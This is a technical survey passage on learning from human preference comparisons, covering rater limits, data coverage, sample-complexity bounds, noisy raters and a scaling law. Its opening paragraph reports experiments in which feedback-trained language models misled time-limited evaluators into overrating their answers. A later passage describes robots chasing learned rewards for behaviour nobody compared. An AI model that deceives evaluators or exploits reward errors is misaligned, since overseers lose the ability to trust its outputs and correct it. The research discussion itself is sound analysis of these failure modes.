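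The evidence from people that Lang and Forré cite comes from experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models trained on human feedback misled evaluators with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. The experiments support the basic worry, but they don't test whether a learner that models the evaluators' beliefs can recover what they wanted.

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by showing raters more. For the program that frees up disk space, a list of the deleted files would be enough. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap labels on partial views with a few expensive ones on full views, or letting raters ask the system what it did. Asking helps only if the answers are reliable, and getting a system to report the information it has is an unsolved problem.

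Even a complete record of an interaction leaves out what happens afterwards. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes hidden information from a rater's wrong predictions about later consequences. The analysis by Lang and colleagues does not cover these wrong predictions. For example, a customer may read all of a chatbot's advice and approve of it, then find out a week later that it was bad.

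## How many comparisons are needed, and of which trajectories

A real dataset contains a limited number of labels on a limited set of trajectories. Both limits affect how good a policy the learner can find, even if raters see everything and their labels follow the assumed model.

### Measuring coverage

Suppose the tea robot has to learn from old recordings. In these, it left the kitchen through the hall 25% of the time and through the dining room 75% of the time, and it always went from the hall to the study. It never used the kitchen's garden door. The reward for going through that door could be −10 or +10 without changing the probability of any label, as with the reward for entering the locked cellar. A learner that fits every label perfectly might therefore send the robot into the garden even if the true reward for doing so is −10.

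The usual measure of coverage compares a policy π with the policy μ that produced the data. Let dπ(h, s, a) be the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and define dμ(h, s, a) in the same way. Then

C(π) = the maximum over h, s and a of dπ(h, s, a) / dμ(h, s, a).

A lower C means better coverage. A policy that always takes the tea through the hall uses that route four times as often as it appears in the recordings, so its C is 4. Any policy that uses the garden door has an infinite C.

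Data that cover one good policy are enough if the learner is pessimistic. A pessimistic learner considers all the rewards that fit the labels about equally well, and judges each policy by one that makes it look bad. Under such a reward the garden route looks terrible, so the robot takes the hall. The drawback is that if the garden route is actually the best, the robot will never find out. The robots of Tien and colleagues had no such safeguard, and they pursued high learned rewards for behaviour that nobody had compared.

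### One score for a whole trajectory

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) work out how much data a pessimistic learner needs. They begin with numerical scores instead of comparisons. A task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and each recorded trajectory has a single score between 0 and H. The score can be noisy, but on average it equals the return. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that

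H⁴ · C(π*) / ε²

trajectories are enough to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of that of the best policy, π*.

Their method, OPAC, alternates between two updates. The first fits per-step rewards and value estimates that agree with the scores and with each other, choosing those that make the current policy look worst relative to the recorded behaviour. The second makes actions with higher estimated values more likely. The guarantee assumes that the learner's function classes contain the true reward and are rich enough to represent the values.

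Ren and Xie also prove that no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. The hard tasks in their proof look simple. The agent passes through the same sequence of states whatever it does, and chooses between two actions in each. C is at most 2, and the agent only has to learn which action in each state gives more reward.

A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. Suppose the better action at each step gives δ more reward, the data contain both actions equally often, and every score is either 0 or H. To find the better action at a step, the learner compares the average scores of trajectories that take each action. With n trajectories, the standard error of that comparison is about H/√n. If δ is no larger than this, the learner is close to guessing and picks the worse action at about half of the steps. It then loses roughly Hδ/2, which can be as large as H²/(2√n). Keeping this loss below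 ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories.

For ten steps and an allowed error of 1, H⁴/ε² is 10,000. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 16, or by 4 if the allowed error also doubles.

When the learner sees the reward of every step, the lower bound is on the order of H³/ε², so receiving only a single score raises the bound by a factor of H. Ren and Xie attribute that factor to combining H rewards into one number, because their hard tasks have no other source of difficulty. However, the H³ bound comes from different tasks, in which the learner also has to work out the transitions. In the simple chain of states, the calculation above would give only H²/ε² if the learner saw every reward, so the single score raises the bound even more there. The result also depends on the scores being very noisy. If each score were the exact return, H + 1 well-chosen trajectories would be enough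 to find the better action at every step of the chain.

### From scores to comparisons

To learn from comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error on scores with the usual cross-entropy loss. The bound keeps its H⁴C/ε², but the Bradley–Terry model multiplies it by about 1 + 1/α, where

α = ½β²p(1 − p)

and p is the probability that the rater picks the better of two trajectories whose returns differ by H, the largest possible difference. This α is half the information that one label gives about such a difference, so it is tiny when the returns lie far apart and the rater almost never errs. With β = 1, the factor grows very quickly:

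| Steps H | Rater's error rate when returns differ by H | Factor 1 + 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 300 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 44,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 970 million |

A noisier rater helps here too. With ten steps and β = 0.24, the factor is only about 460.

A second constant limits how much one surprising label can change the loss. It also grows with βH, but it appears in a smaller term of the bound.

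Ren and Xie treat these constants as fixed and describe the dependence on H as essentially unchanged. This is misleading for a rater with a fixed β, because the factor grows exponentially with the number of steps. But the bound may be far too pessimistic. The proof treats every pair as being as uninformative as the most extreme one, and there is no matching lower bound for comparisons. In a 20-step task where each step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the returns of two random trajectories typically differ by about 3, while the largest possible difference is 20.

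### Covered steps in uncovered combinations

A learner can be unable to find the best policy even when the recordings cover individual steps well. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a left and a right action. Half of the recordings go left then right, and the other half go right then left. Each action appears in half of the recordings at each step, so C is 2 for the policy that always goes right.

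Let x and y be how much more reward going right earns than going left at the first and second steps. The returns of the two recorded trajectories differ by x − y, so raters see a tie both when x = y = 1 and when x = y = −1. No number of comparisons between these trajectories can distinguish the two cases, even though the best policy always goes right in the first and always goes left in the second. If the learner could see the reward of each step, the same recordings would be enough.

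Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this difference between preference data and reward data is general. For any C above 1, there are tasks in which the learner falls short by an amount that more comparisons do not reduce, even though the return is a sum of step rewards. They therefore measure coverage over whole trajectories, using the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. That ratio is infinite for the policy of always going right.

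Covering whole trajectories is much harder. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random for 20 steps, C is 2 for any fixed sequence of actions, but the ratio for the whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons must grow with this ratio in the worst case. The number can be much smaller if the reward has a known form, such as a weighted sum of a few features, because comparisons of some trajectories then also reveal the returns of others.

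Ren and Xie need only the steps to be covered, because they assume that both trajectories in every pair come from the same policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Such a policy can't produce a mix of only left-then-right and right-then-left trajectories. If it picks each action half the time at each step, a quarter of its trajectories go right twice. Under this assumption, a lemma shows that a reward's error on the expected return of π is at most √(H · C(π)) times its typical error on the recorded returns. With 20 steps and C = 2, this multiplier is about 6, whereas the whole-trajectory ratio gives about 1,000. A dataset that pools recordings from several policies can break the assumption, for example if one policy always goes left then right and another always goes right then left.

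The method of Zhan and colleagues keeps every reward that fits the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. For each policy, it finds the smallest lead in expected return over a reference policy under any of these rewards. It then picks the policy for which this smallest lead is largest. It compares policies with a reference because comparisons don't determine the level of the returns. If the reference is the behaviour in the data, the chosen policy does at least as well as that behaviour, apart from statistical error. Finding this policy exactly is computationally hard in general.

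Their bound also grows exponentially with the range of returns. To avoid this, they suggest having raters compare two actions in the same state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. In a 20-step task, returns might differ by 20 while the worst single mistake lowers the return by 1. With β = 1, a rater would then pick the worse action at least 27% of the time, so every label would be informative. As with the regret model, the rater must know what optimal behaviour looks like.

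### When the learner chooses what to compare

A learner that can practise in the environment doesn't depend on old recordings. It can try going right twice and ask a rater about the result. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) showed how to turn this kind of preference learning into ordinary reinforcement learning.

They place a program between the raters and a standard algorithm that expects numerical rewards. The program keeps a set of rewards that are consistent with the labels so far, and one fixed trajectory for comparison. Whenever the algorithm needs a score for a new trajectory, the program does the following:

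1. It checks whether all the remaining rewards roughly agree on how much better or worse the new trajectory is than the fixed one.
2. If they agree, it returns that difference as the score without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it asks raters to compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of votes into a difference in return, and removes the rewards that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs as many practice episodes as it would with numerical rewards, provided it still works when those rewards contain small errors. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward can be and how accurately it must be estimated, but not directly on the number of episodes. For a task with S states and A actions, one standard algorithm needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes. If raters compare single steps, they must also make about H²S²A²/(λ²ε²) comparisons, where λ is the smallest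 slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. This number can be very large because, under the Bradley–Terry model, λ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible differences grows.

The program needs this curve to choose between a safe and a risky action. If the curve is flat, as with an error-free rater, the program again can't choose. Wang and colleagues also show that if the curve is unknown, the same comparisons can support opposite choices. In their example, raters prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, 2 to 3 in 80%, and 1 to 3 in 90.3%. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and to outcome 3 otherwise is slightly worse than outcome 2 under the first set of rewards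 and slightly better under the second. The log-odds pass the cycle test, so that test can't confirm that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

When no reward fits the labels, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly randomised, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, this policy picks each a third of the time. The learner can use existing methods to find it by solving a game between two copies of itself. But when chance affects the outcome, a policy that wins most of its comparisons may not have the highest expected return, as in Zhang and Ying's example.

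### When every step has to succeed

All these bounds assume that the return is a sum over steps. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is correct only if every step is valid. Ren and Xie show that learning can become infeasible when the score is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise.

A combination lock has H switches, each with two positions, and opens only if every switch is in its correct position. With 20 switches, getting 19 right earns the same as getting none right. If the score instead counted the correct switches, each switch would affect it. A random attempt opens the lock with probability 1/2ᴴ, so almost all the recorded attempts are failures, which reveal very little. Comparisons wouldn't help, because two failures have the same return.

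Ren and Xie prove that, with n trajectories, the expected shortfall in the probability of success can be at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

To get it below 1/8, a learner needs more than 262,144 trajectories when there are 20 steps and more than 268 million when there are 30. A learner needs this many even when C is at most 2 and nothing in the environment is random. If someone marked each switch as right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

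Other ways of combining steps fall between these extremes. Ren and Xie give conditions under which the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with H. The main one limits how much two sets of step rewards can differ if they produce nearly the same outcomes. Two locks with opposite combinations violate it, because they differ at every switch but only two of the 2ᴴ attempts would tell them apart. The condition isn't always necessary. When the return is a sum, potential shaping changes the step rewards without changing any outcome, and learning is still possible.

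### Several imperfect raters

More raters can reduce random noise, but raters may also make systematic errors. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that practises for K episodes. In each episode, M raters each compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. An actual rater's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal rater's, and for each rater these differences add up to at most ω over all the episodes.

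They measure the learner's total shortfall, which is the sum over episodes of how far its expected win rate against the reference falls below the best possible. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the cost of learning unknown transitions, their method keeps this to

√(K/M) + ω,

and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 100, so each rater's probabilities are off by one percentage point on average. The bound is then 50 + 100 = 150. With 100 raters it is 10 + 100 = 110, and adding more raters can hardly improve it.

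Their method gives less weight to comparisons where its predictions are uncertain, which limits the harm from a few biased labels. A standard method that pools all labels and treats their errors as random can have a shortfall on the order of ω√K. In the example, that is 10,000, about the same as the shortfall from losing every comparison that the best policy would win.

The bound is useful only if the total error grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A rater who is always off by one percentage point has an ω of K/100, so the bound allows a constant shortfall in every episode. The bound also treats all errors as equally harmful. For example, flipping 10% of labels at random changes a probability of 0.9 to 0.82. Over 10,000 episodes this adds up to an ω of 800, although a learner that knows the flip rate can correct for the flips.

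### How much more comparisons buy

In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the gain in reward grows like √min(log n, D), where n is the number of comparisons and D is how far the policy may move from its starting point. The best D is therefore roughly proportional to log n, so doubling it is worthwhile only if the developer squares the number of comparisons. If D is too small, the policy improves less than the labels would allow, and if it is too large, the policy starts to exploit errors in the learned reward.

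To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they took the answer that the trained model scored highest, out of as many as 8,192, and scored it with the large model. Without noise, the square root of log n, where n is the number of comparisons, explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain, while a linear function of n explained less than 60%. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log n only from 2.5 to 3.6.

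They then drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model instead, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noise-free versions. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit of about 95–96%. For the smallest reward model (0.6 billion parameters), log n without the square root fitted equally well. The wrong labels probably did limited damage because Bradley–Terry mistakes fall mostly on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trend would hold if a third of the labels were wrong in some other pattern.

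The experimenters also used whichever number of candidate answers gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't do without knowing that reward. They have not yet tested the scaling law with human labels.
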